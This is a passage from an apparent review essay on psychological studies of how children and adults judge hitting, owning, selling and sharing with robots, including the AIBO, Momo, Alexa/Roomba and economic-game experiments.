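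But nobody had asked the owners about morality. An owner describing an ordinary afternoon might write that her AIBO wants its ball, but she has no reason to write that kicking the robot would be wrong unless someone threatens to do it. The 12% measures how often owners bring up moral standing unprompted, while the 76% measures how often children affirm it when an adult asks about it. The level of concern among owners could be anywhere in between.

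What children say can also hide differences that show up in what they do. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, in *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, studied 80 children aged roughly three to six, who played with both AIBO and a stuffed dog. The children's answers hardly distinguished the two. On average, 66% credited AIBO with mental states and 64% credited the stuffed dog with them, while 63% and 67% granted them moral standing. The children's behaviour was quite different:

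| Behaviour | Occurrences with AIBO | Occurrences with the stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Affection, such as petting | 294 | 310 |
| Mistreatment, such as throwing or thumping | 39 | 184 |
| Apprehension, such as flinching | 143 | 1 |
| Attempts to get a response | 683 | 180 |
| Making the dog move or "speak" | 20 | 207 |

Children who make a stuffed dog hop across the floor are presumably pretending, and some of their answers about its feelings and treatment may have been part of the game. They had less need to pretend with AIBO, which moved by itself. Children who said that mistreating either dog was "not OK" could therefore have been sincere only about AIBO.

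The difference in mistreatment could reflect concern for AIBO, which would fit the animacy account, but it also has more ordinary explanations. Children who flinch when a robot moves are unlikely to pick it up and throw it, and they are more likely to squash a plush toy than a hard, expensive machine. The children also showed nearly equal affection to both, which counts against the idea that they simply cared more about the robot.

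### A robot and a phone, hit with a book

Robovie conversed far better than any robot of the time could on its own. Shen wanted to know how children would judge a robot that families could already buy. She used RoboMe, a humanoid about 12 inches tall with an iPhone for a face, and introduced it as Momo. She had 120 participants, half aged 8 or 9 and half aged 14 or 15. Sixty of the 120 met the complete robot, and the other 60 met a virtual version, the iPhone on a stand with the same face, voice and software.

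Momo talked about its hobbies, told a silly joke and often misunderstood what people said. The complete robot also shook hands and danced. After about eight minutes, a research assistant came in to fetch a book and asked Momo how it was. Momo answered a different question. The assistant tried five times, said this was frustrating and hit Momo on the head with the book. The face on the screen looked dazed and then went blank, and Momo said it had lost some data.

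Participants judged this act and then the same act against a human, a pet and a basic phone used only for calls and texts. An objection counted as moral if it met the same three conditions as in the Robovie study. The percentages for the human, the pet and the phone come from the participants who had met the complete robot:

| Judgment | Age | Robot | Virtual Momo | Human | Pet | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
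| Not all right to hit | 8–9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| | 14–15 | 90 | 57 | 100 | 100 | 47 |
| Moral objection to hitting | 8–9 | 93 | 47 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| | 14–15 | 43 | 17 | 97 | 100 | 0 |
| Not all right to own and sell | 8–9 | 7 | 7 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| | 14–15 | 0 | 7 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| Not all right to experiment on | 8–9 | 55 | 30 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| | 14–15 | 3 | 7 | 100 | 67 | 0 |

An answer of "not all right" can be misleading without the reason behind it. Of the 30 younger children who had met the robot, 21 objected to hitting the phone, but only one did so on moral grounds for the phone's own sake. Similarly, 27 of the 30 teenagers objected to hitting the robot, but only 13 of them met the conditions for a moral objection. Some of the other 14 may have cared about Momo but thought that another country could have different rules.

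Across both age groups, 68% objected morally to hitting this limited robot, while 31% objected morally to shutting the far more impressive Robovie in a closet. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because Shen counted any appeal to the robot's emotions as a moral reason, even when participants described those emotions as artificial. Without these appeals, the figure falls to 53%. The rest of the difference is probably due to the acts themselves, since children generally consider physical harm more serious than unfairness or hurt feelings. Neither percentage is a good measure of how much people care about robots in general.

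Shen asked whether owning and selling the robot was "all right", and almost nobody objected. This makes it less likely that the word "can" explains the similar answers about Robovie. Every participant who had met the robot objected to hitting a pet, but about 5% objected to owning and selling one. The younger children answered almost the same way about the robot as about a pet. Their combination of answers therefore doesn't require a new ontological category, since they already applied it to cats and dogs.

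The teenagers' answers were more unusual. Many objected morally to hitting the robot, but only one in 30 objected to experimenting on it, while two thirds objected to experimenting on a pet. Shen suggests that younger children see freedom from experiments as protection from harm, whereas teenagers see it as self-determination, which they do not grant to robots. This explains the robot's low figure better than the pet's high one. The experiment used a new kind of electromagnetic wave that might improve on X-rays, and teenagers may have thought that it could harm an animal but not a machine. The figure for humans is not directly comparable with the others, because only the question about humans included the detail that the subject had not agreed.

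### Whether the robot's movement made the difference

Among the younger children, 93% objected morally to hitting the robot and 47% to hitting its virtual counterpart. Among the teenagers, the figures were 43% and 17%. The two versions had the same face, voice and replies, but only the robot moved around, so the animacy account predicts this difference.

Having a body also affects whether a blow can hit the character. When someone strikes a phone displaying Momo's face with a book, the book hits the phone, but it is unclear whether it hits Momo, just as slapping a television does not hurt the newsreader. The robot was in the same room as the book and had a head to hit. Shen similarly suggests that the physical world can affect a robot in more ways than it can affect a character on a screen.

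An earlier study that Shen discusses fits this explanation. Freier (2008) had children aged 8 and 9 watch someone insult a human-looking virtual character for a poor move at noughts and crosses, and the character protested that its feelings were hurt. 90% of the children judged the insult a moral violation, by a looser standard that did not require them to give a moral reason. An insult can reach a character on a screen in a way that a book cannot. The comparison is only suggestive because the character, its protest and the scoring all differed from Shen's.

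Perceived feeling may also have contributed to the children's concern. Of the 30 younger children who met the robot, 22 appealed to its emotions when they objected morally to the blow, compared with 12 of the 30 who met the virtual version. Only 10 mentioned physical harm to the robot, and the number of moral objections stayed the same when Shen excluded those reasons. The robot's body may therefore have made it seem more capable of being upset, which may have increased concern. Shen did not ask everyone directly whether Momo had feelings, so the children who made no moral objection could have held the same belief without mentioning it.

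The virtual Momo is also a problem for a strict version of the animacy account. It stayed on its stand, yet nearly half of the younger children objected morally to hitting it. It could talk and change its expression, which may be lifelike enough, but then animacy no longer means movement in the ordinary sense. To separate movement from having a body, researchers would have to keep the robot the same and vary only whether children see it move by itself or see someone steer it. Nearly all the children in the Robovie study believed the robot acted by itself. Only about 17 agreed with the other child's suspicion or were unsure, too few for a useful comparison.

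### Feelings that someone programmed

Many of Shen's participants knew that Momo was a machine but still objected to hitting it. Some said that its feelings were artificial but still counted. One 14-year-old said that if "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad". Another was not sure that Momo had real feelings but thought its reaction was enough to make hitting it wrong. Among participants with a moral objection to hitting the robot, 10 of the 28 younger children and 7 of the 13 teenagers gave reasons like these, which nobody gave for the human, the pet or the phone.

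Shen regards this as a sign that children are forming a new ontological category. The reasoning also fits the perceived-mind account without a new category, because most of these participants thought Momo had feelings and just had an unusual theory of where the feelings came from. The answers do count against the idea that knowing a robot is a machine is enough to end concern. Adults who read about the robot babies with silicon chips mostly inferred from the construction that the babies felt less, while these children drew a different conclusion from a similar fact.

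Shen also tested whether familiarity with technology could explain why teenagers were less concerned than younger children. Parents reported how much their children used phones, computers and robots. None of the three significantly predicted moral objections to hitting Momo, and none changed the difference between the ages. This is some evidence that contact with machines does not reduce concern. It is weaker evidence about the effect of knowledge, because a child can use a tablet for hours without learning anything about how a program produces a sad face.

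The reasons changed with age. Among participants who objected morally to hitting the robot, 79% of the younger children mentioned its welfare, compared with 23% of the teenagers. Mentions of fairness rose from 7% to 38%. One participant, for example, said the blow was unfair because Momo had trouble hearing. The teenagers' percentages are based on only 13 people, but similar shifts from harm to fairness occur when children judge the treatment of other humans. Part of the change may therefore reflect how children learn to argue about morality rather than what they learn about robots.

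### The robot, its owner or the person who hits it

Children also object to mistreating machines they do not think can feel much. Neuroscience News' *Kids Judge Alexa Smarter Than Roomba, but Say Both Deserve Kindness* describes a 2023 study in which Teresa Flanagan and colleagues interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 at a science museum. The children watched 20-second clips of the smart speaker Alexa and the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba. They thought neither would feel a pinch, but they rated Alexa much more capable of thinking and of getting upset when someone was mean to it. They still said it was wrong to hit or yell at either one, though older children found doing so slightly more acceptable.

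If the wrongness of yelling depended on perceived feeling, yelling at Alexa should have seemed clearly worse to the children than yelling at the Roomba. Flanagan points out that they objected to yelling at the Roomba even though it could not hear them. The paper's abstract reports that children's beliefs about machines fell into three clusters, about whether machines have experiences, have minds, and deserve moral treatment. So children's views about how to treat a device were partly separate from their views about its mind.

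One 10-year-old said that yelling at the robot was not okay because it might break the microphone sensors, and another said it was not okay because the robot would feel really sad. Both would give the same answer on a questionnaire, but only the second was concerned for the robot. Flanagan asks whether children object to hitting such devices because it is morally wrong or because they are somebody's property and might break.

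Others may simply disapprove of the person who does the hitting, as some viewers of the robot-abuse videos did. The assistant who struck Momo had lost her temper with a machine that was doing its best with poor speech recognition, and someone could think badly of her for that whatever happened to Momo. The three kinds of objection should respond to different changes in the story:

| Object of concern | Possible reason | Change that should weaken the objection |
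|---|---|---|
| The robot | It will feel sad | Evidence that it feels nothing |
| The owner | The sensors might break | The owner agrees, or the robot cannot break |
| The character of the person hitting it | Hitting things in anger shows a lack of self-control | The blow is part of a calm safety test |

Rating scales do not solve the problem, because a high rating can reflect concern for people rather than for Momo. Shen asked participants to rate the seriousness of the blow from 1 to 9. Of the 60 who had no moral objection on Momo's behalf, 36 still chose 5 or higher. All 36 had given reasons to do with people, 28 of them about material loss and 8 about someone's feelings. This probably explains why participants were much more likely to object morally to hitting the robot than to hitting the virtual Momo, but did not rate hitting the robot as significantly more serious. As Shen notes, striking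 somebody's iPhone may seem just as bad as striking somebody's robot.

Comparing the robot with a phone helps somewhat, because a person who dislikes waste or bad temper should object to hitting either one. Among the teenagers who met the robot, 90% objected to hitting it and 47% to hitting a phone. The difference of 43 points happens to equal the percentage who objected morally on the robot's behalf. For the younger children, the same subtraction gives 30 points (100 − 70), far below the 93% who objected morally. Most of these children had one reason not to hit Momo that also applied to the phone and another that did not, and the subtraction leaves out children who had both. A basic phone is also cheaper than a robot, so the comparison does not fully control for the cost of damage.

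Asking people for their reasons also has limits. A young child may care about a robot but be unable to say why, and an adult may wince first and only then find a respectable argument about property. Neither would meet the Robovie study's strict conditions, even if their concern was sincere.

The ambiguity of "not okay" weakens some findings more than others. It makes overall concern for robots look higher than it is, and it distorts comparisons between a costly robot and a cheap toy. It matters less when researchers randomly assign two descriptions of the same robot, as in the experiments with Vector and Corion. Breaking Vector costs its owner the same whether or not participants read that it has a mind, so cost alone cannot explain why those who read that it had one condemned its mistreatment more. The description could still affect what they thought of the attacker, since someone who shakes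 a robot that supposedly gets upset seems crueller than someone who shakes a machine.

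## Owning, selling, giving away and sharing

People who give a robot away treat it as property, while people who give something to a robot treat it as a recipient. When a father gives the family robot to a neighbour, people's reactions show whether they think a robot can be owned and passed on. When a child gives the robot one of her stickers, her gift may show whether she thinks it has a claim on others. People can treat a robot in both ways without contradiction, just as many people buy a puppy and later buy it a Christmas present.

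Questions about ownership can also be about whether something belongs to somebody or whether it is all right to own it. A vegan may agree that a hen belongs to the farmer and still think nobody should own hens. Shen asked the moral question, whether owning and selling Momo was "all right", while "can a person own Robovie?" could be either question.

### Autonomy makes a being harder to own

*Autonomy, the moral circle, and the limits of ownership* (Starmans, 2023) describes experiments that Starmans and Friedman published in 2016. Adults recruited online read stories in which someone paid for or created a human, an alien, a robot or a human-like biological creation. In some versions the being was autonomous, meaning it could make its own decisions, resist instructions and be responsible for its actions. Participants judged whether the buyer or creator owned the being.

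They were less likely to say so if the being was autonomous, whichever of the four kinds it was. The experiments also examined intelligence, emotional capacity and self-awareness, but Starmans reports that only autonomy had a significant effect. The result for emotional capacity matters most here because, in the experiments with Vector, describing the robot's feelings made people condemn its mistreatment more. If emotional capacity has little effect on judgments of ownership, people could believe that a robot suffers when someone hits it and still regard it as somebody's property. However, the experiments may have missed a small effect.

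The description of autonomy also combines several ideas. A robot that can resist instructions is hard to control, and control is a common sign of ownership. A robot that is responsible for its own actions comes close to having no owner who answers for them. Participants may have responded to either of these ideas rather than to the robot's capacity to decide for itself.

Kind had a separate effect. Participants were less likely to say that someone owned a human than that someone owned any of the other beings. The exception was a man who willingly sold himself into slavery. Participants were more likely to say that the buyer owned him, apparently because the sale respected his autonomy.

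A being's autonomy did not affect how morally acceptable participants found paying for it and keeping it. So the participants who doubted that anyone owned the autonomous robot did not think it was worse to have bought it. Perhaps they thought the payment had not transferred ownership. Buying a human may also have seemed so bad, and buying a robot so harmless, that autonomy could do little to change either judgment.

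Either way, the experiments explain judgments about whether a robot belongs to someone better than they explain judgments about whether selling it is wrong, and the original puzzle is about both.

### The moral circle and self-ownership

Boyer (2022) argues in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* that people do not need a theory of property to sense that something is "hers". He thinks the intuition comes from two mental systems. One handles competition for resources and exists in many species, while the other handles cooperation that benefits both sides, such as communal sharing and trade.

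Boyer's model also has to explain why people once thought they could own other people. In a passage Starmans quotes, Boyer argues that defenders of slavery depicted enslaved people as essentially different from full human beings. Abolitionism came from a widening of the "moral circle", the set of beings whose treatment people think matters morally, and did not require a new idea of what ownership is.

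Starmans objects that being inside the moral circle is different from being impossible to own. When people rank beings by moral standing, they put family and friends first, followed by other humans, animals and plants, with murderers and child molesters last. Dogs, chickens and bees therefore rank above murderers. Yet people are comfortable owning these animals, and they do not usually think that anyone can own a murderer, however much they despise him.

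These examples are good evidence that ownership does not depend simply on how much people care about a being, but they are weaker evidence against a version of the moral circle based on membership. A defender of Boyer could say that a murderer is still a person with whom others could make an agreement, however much they hate him. But the defender would also have to explain why dogs, which people care about deeply, are not members. The obvious explanation is that dogs are not human, which turns the moral circle into an account based on kind.

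Starmans proposes instead that autonomous beings own themselves, an idea she traces to John Locke, and so cannot belong to anyone else. She supports this with studies of children aged 4 to 7. In one, children were more likely to say that a bear or an invented alien animal belonged to a homeowner if he had controlled its movements by caging it. In another, children said that parents own their children, but not that children own their parents or that teachers own their students. They made an exception for a girl like Pippi Longstocking, who lived next door to her parents and made all her own decisions.

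The bear example suggests that control may matter apart from autonomy, because a cage limits what a bear can do without changing its ability to decide. Researchers could easily test this with robots by describing the same autonomous robot with and without a remote off switch. If the switch makes people more willing to say that the robot belongs to its buyer, they are responding to control as well as to the robot's mind.

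Adults do not agree that parents own babies, even though babies have very little autonomy, which is a problem for the autonomy account. Starmans explains this with an overriding principle, held at least by modern Western adults, that people cannot be owned, with exceptions such as the man who sells himself. Because this principle applies to a kind of being, her account needs category as well as autonomy. It also implies that people will reject ownership even of a baby who cannot decide anything, but will doubt that a robot has an owner only if it seems autonomous.

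If only beings outside the moral circle can be owned, the children who objected to putting Robovie in the closet should have denied that anyone could own it, but most did not. Starmans instead has to explain why they did not see a robot that argued with an adult and seemed to act by itself as its own owner. One possible reason is that Robovie went into the closet despite its protests, while the autonomous beings in the 2016 stories could resist instructions.

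### Creations that cause harm

*The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (2026), an article in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, suggests that people's judgments about who owns an autonomous robot depend partly on whether it did good or harm, not on its autonomy alone. In seven experiments, people judged that created agents belonged to their inventors more if the agents had caused harm. Created agents are a broader group than robots, and the article describes them as a staple of fiction that technology is making more viable.

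Responsibility is one possible explanation. Suppose an inventor builds a gardening robot that cuts down a neighbour's roses. The neighbour wants somebody to pay for them, and calling the robot the inventor's property makes it clear who should. If the robot had watered the roses instead, nobody would need to settle whose it was. On this explanation, moral judgment affects perceived ownership, much as it may affect perceived mind when someone harms a robot.

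Perceived autonomy could also explain the result if people see harm as a malfunction. But harm can just as easily suggest more autonomy. A robot that cuts down roses against its inventor's wishes seems to be making its own decisions, so on Starmans's account it should seem less owned.

The result fits Boyer's account better than the comparison with murderers does. A creation that harms people may fall out of the moral circle and therefore become easier to own. Researchers could test this explanation against one based on responsibility by asking people whether a stranger may buy the harmful robot. If the robot has lost moral standing, it should become easier for anyone to own. If people only want someone held responsible for the damage, the robot should seem more closely tied to its inventor, and selling it to a stranger might even look like a way to avoid paying for the damage.

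### Two explanations for condemning harm and allowing sale

People could condemn hitting a robot and allow its sale because the two judgments depend on different capacities. Whether it is wrong to hit a robot would depend on its perceived experience, and whether someone can own it would depend on its perceived autonomy. A robot that seemed able to feel but not to decide for itself would then be wrong to hit and fine to sell. Alternatively, robots could belong to a category that permits ownership whatever their minds are like, and the objection to hitting them could come from something else. The evidence is divided:

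| Result | Different capacities | A category that permits ownership |
|---|---|---|
| People condemn mistreatment more when they read that a robot has feelings | Predicted | Not explained by category |
| Autonomy makes a robot seem less owned, but emotional capacity has no significant effect | Predicted | Not predicted if the category alone decides |
| Humans seem less owned than other beings, separately from autonomy | Explained only if people see more autonomy in humans | Predicted |
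| Autonomy doesn't change how acceptable it is to pay for a being and keep it | Not predicted if this judgment also follows autonomy | Predicted |
| Children object to hitting robots and pets but allow people to own and sell both | Fits if both seem to feel but not to be autonomous | Fits if the category includes all non-humans |
| Created agents seem more owned after causing harm | Not predicted unless harm lowers perceived autonomy | Not predicted |

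A strict category rule cannot explain people's judgments of who owns what, because autonomy affected those judgments for robots. A looser rule could explain them if category sets a starting point and autonomy moves people away from it. The category explanation does better for judgments about the morality of buying and keeping, because autonomy did not affect them.

The relevant category also seems to be "non-human" rather than "robot". In the 2016 experiments, participants judged humans differently from the other beings, which included robots, living aliens and biological creations. If people had a separate category for robots that made owning them more acceptable, they should have found it more acceptable to own an autonomous robot than an equally autonomous alien. The broad pattern shows no sign of this, but a new ontological category might still affect other judgments about robots.

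Pauketat and colleagues found that describing the assistant Corion as autonomous also increased support for treating robots and AIs well, so harm judgments do not depend on experience alone. They did not ask whether Corion's boss owned it or could sell it.

No study covered here varied a robot's feeling and autonomy independently and then asked about hitting, owning and selling that robot. If judgments about hitting and owning depend on different capacities, describing the robot as able to feel should increase objections to hitting it much more than it reduces perceived ownership, and describing it as autonomous should do the reverse. Researchers would need to ask separately whether selling the robot would make it the buyer's property and whether the sale would be wrong. They should also ask whether the robot would suffer from changing homes, since that could make the sale seem wrong even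 to people who are certain that the robot has an owner.

### A sticker for the child or the bin

A robot can be owned and still have a claim on others. A robot that helped tidy the house may seem to deserve the same reward as a child who did the same work. Two online experiments with 273 children aged 4 to 9 tested this using a situation where sharing equally meant wasting something.

The children heard that two characters had tidied up well, but that the experimenter had only one sticker left as a prize. She could give it to one of them, always a child, or throw it away, and she gave it to the child. The other character, either a second child or a robot called Patricc, would have received nothing either way, so the task measures concern about unequal treatment separately from concern about what that character could have had. In earlier research, children often preferred throwing away an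 extra item to giving one child more than another, but they gave it to the child when the other recipient was a box.

In the first experiment, 139 children in the United States saw a picture of one of the two pairs. They rated how fair the decision was, from 1 ("very unfair") to 4 ("very fair"), and how mad the character without a sticker would be, also from 1 to 4. The children rated leaving out the robot as fairer than leaving out a child (2.05 and 1.53 on average), but both averages were on the unfair side of the scale. They expected the robot to be almost as mad as the child (3.17 and 3.28).

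Perceived anger alone does not easily explain this. For the difference of 0.11 in anger to produce the difference of 0.52 in fairness, each point of anger would have to change fairness by 0.52 / 0.11 = 4.7 points, but the scale is only 3 points wide. The true difference in anger could be larger, perhaps 0.4, which would make the required effect more plausible but still large. The fact that it was a robot may have mattered in itself, or the children may have thought a sticker was of no use to it.

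The second experiment, with 134 children in Israel, began with an 11-second video of Patricc moving jerkily. Each child judged both pairs:

| Rating, 1 to 4 | Ages 4–5: child left out | Ages 4–5: robot left out | Ages 8–9: child left out | Ages 8–9: robot left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fair the decision was | 1.98 | 2.17 | 1.49 | 2.78 |
| How mad the character would be | 3.20 | 3.15 | 3.59 | 1.78 |

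The youngest children hardly distinguished between the robot and the child. The oldest thought the robot would mind much less than the child would, and on average they found it more fair than unfair to leave the robot out. Perceived anger and perceived unfairness vary together with age, as the perceived-mind account predicts. As in the other age comparisons, learning about machines could have changed both.

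The researchers think the video showed children how mechanical the robot was, whereas those who saw only a picture may have imagined a robot from a film. That would explain why the second experiment found a clear difference in expected anger and the first did not. But the experiments also took place in different countries, and judging both pairs could have encouraged children to contrast them. Even in their first judgments, though, children thought the robot was significantly less likely to be angry, so contrast is not the whole explanation. Showing the video to only half of the children in one country would test whether the video caused the difference.

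The children could also ask the experimenter to take the sticker back and throw it away. In the first experiment, 58% wanted this when a child had been left out and 41% when a robot had, but the difference was not reliable. In the second, the children were significantly more willing to let the winner keep the sticker when the loser was a robot.

### Games for money

De Kleijn, van Es and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphization of artificial agents leads to fair and strategic, but not altruistic behavior*, had adults at Leiden University play for money against a woman, a robot with a head and large eyes, a spider-like robot or a laptop. The opponent sat across from the participant, and none of the machines moved or spoke. The researchers recruited 136 people but analysed only the 120 women, because there were so few men. Participants could keep 18.75% of what they won, so giving the opponent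 a larger share cost them real money.

Participants first played the Dictator Game with 10 euros. On average, they offered the woman 45.4% and the robot with a head 34.2%, which was the only reliable difference between opponents. The robot with a head received the lowest average offer of the four, even though it looked the most human of the machines. De Kleijn and colleagues suggest that it may have seemed uncanny because people expect such robots to move, but the experiment could not test this.

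Participants' views of how human their opponent was did not predict what they gave it. The measure covered feelings, language and physical abilities, so it was broader than perceived experience. The result is still some evidence against the idea that people share with robots because they see minds in them.

Participants then played eight rounds of the Ultimatum Game, in which the other player can refuse an offer, leaving both with nothing. Stakes ranged from 1 to 50 euros. Offers did not differ significantly between the four opponents. They were slightly higher among people who saw their opponent as more human, but this perception explained only about 4% of the variation in offers. The items that best predicted offers were whether the opponent was ambitious, had a goal and understood language, which are closer to agency than to experience.

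A player in this game can make a generous offer for purely selfish reasons. Suppose she has 10 euros and can offer either 1 or 4. She thinks a woman would accept 1 euro only 30% of the time but would always accept 4. Offering the woman 1 euro would then earn the player 0.3 × 9 = 2.70 euros on average, while offering 4 would earn her 6. If she thinks a laptop accepts anything, offering it 1 euro would earn her 9 euros and offering it 4 would earn her 6. She will therefore offer the woman 4 euros and the laptop 1, even if she cares about neither.

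The rules may also have made the offers more alike. Every opponent, human or machine, refused offers below 30%, so anyone who tried a low offer learned to raise it. Because participants rated their opponent only after the games, a refusal could also have made a laptop seem to have a goal.

### Why equal gifts need not mean equal standing

People can give a robot and a person the same amount for different reasons, or give one less without thinking it matters less. The most obvious reason to give a robot less is that it needs less. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, which used the Dictator Game as an indirect measure of how human a robot seems, acknowledges the objection that a robot has nothing to spend money on, but notes that people are still somewhat willing to give robots money. In *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot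 teams*, participants gave humans about two and a half times as much as robots, 27.5 against 10.61 on average. Someone who thinks both have equal standing might divide money this way, just as she might give more food to a hungry stranger than to a friend who has already eaten.

Ownership also makes gifts to robots harder to interpret. If people think of a robot as property, they may assume that any money it receives goes to its owner. They might then give little because they don't want to pay a company, or give a lot because they want to help a family that looks after its robot.

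People can give more to a robot because they like it or find it useful, which has little to do with whether it has any claim on them. De Kleijn, Dev and Mukherjee (2024), in *Behavioral-economic games with commercially available robots*, showed photographs of 18 robots to 361 engineering students in India and asked how much of an imaginary 250 rupees they would give each one. The average was half, ranging from 31% for Cubelets, a set of robotic blocks, to 74% for the humanoid Sophia. The students might well have been less generous with real money.

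The researchers grouped 12 questions about the robots into three indices and used them together to predict the gifts. Likeability had the largest weight (0.111), followed by usefulness (0.056) and human-likeness (0.038), which included feelings and independent planning. When the researchers tested each question separately, the best predictor was whether the student would want to have the robot. Answering "very much" rather than "not at all" went with a gift larger by 42% of the stake, compared with about 20% for whether the robot can feel emotions. Students were therefore most generous to the robots they would like to own, so generosity towards a robot evidently doesn't require believing that it should be free.

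People also give more when they feel watched. In the Leiden experiment, participants who kept most of the 10 euros had to go on sitting opposite the woman they had just treated meanly. They would feel no such embarrassment in front of a laptop, so they may have given the woman more partly to avoid it. An experimenter's presence can instead shrink the difference between recipients by making participants generous to all of them, as may have happened in the children's token game.

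How gifts change with the circumstances is therefore more informative than their size. Researchers could have people anonymously divide something that a robot can use, such as charging time or repairs, and then make the robot less likeable or less useful. If its share fell sharply while an equally disagreeable person's share stayed about the same, people were probably giving to the robot because they liked it or could get something from it. If neither share fell much, the givers may think that the robot is owed something, and the researchers could check by asking them whether keeping everything would have wronged it.
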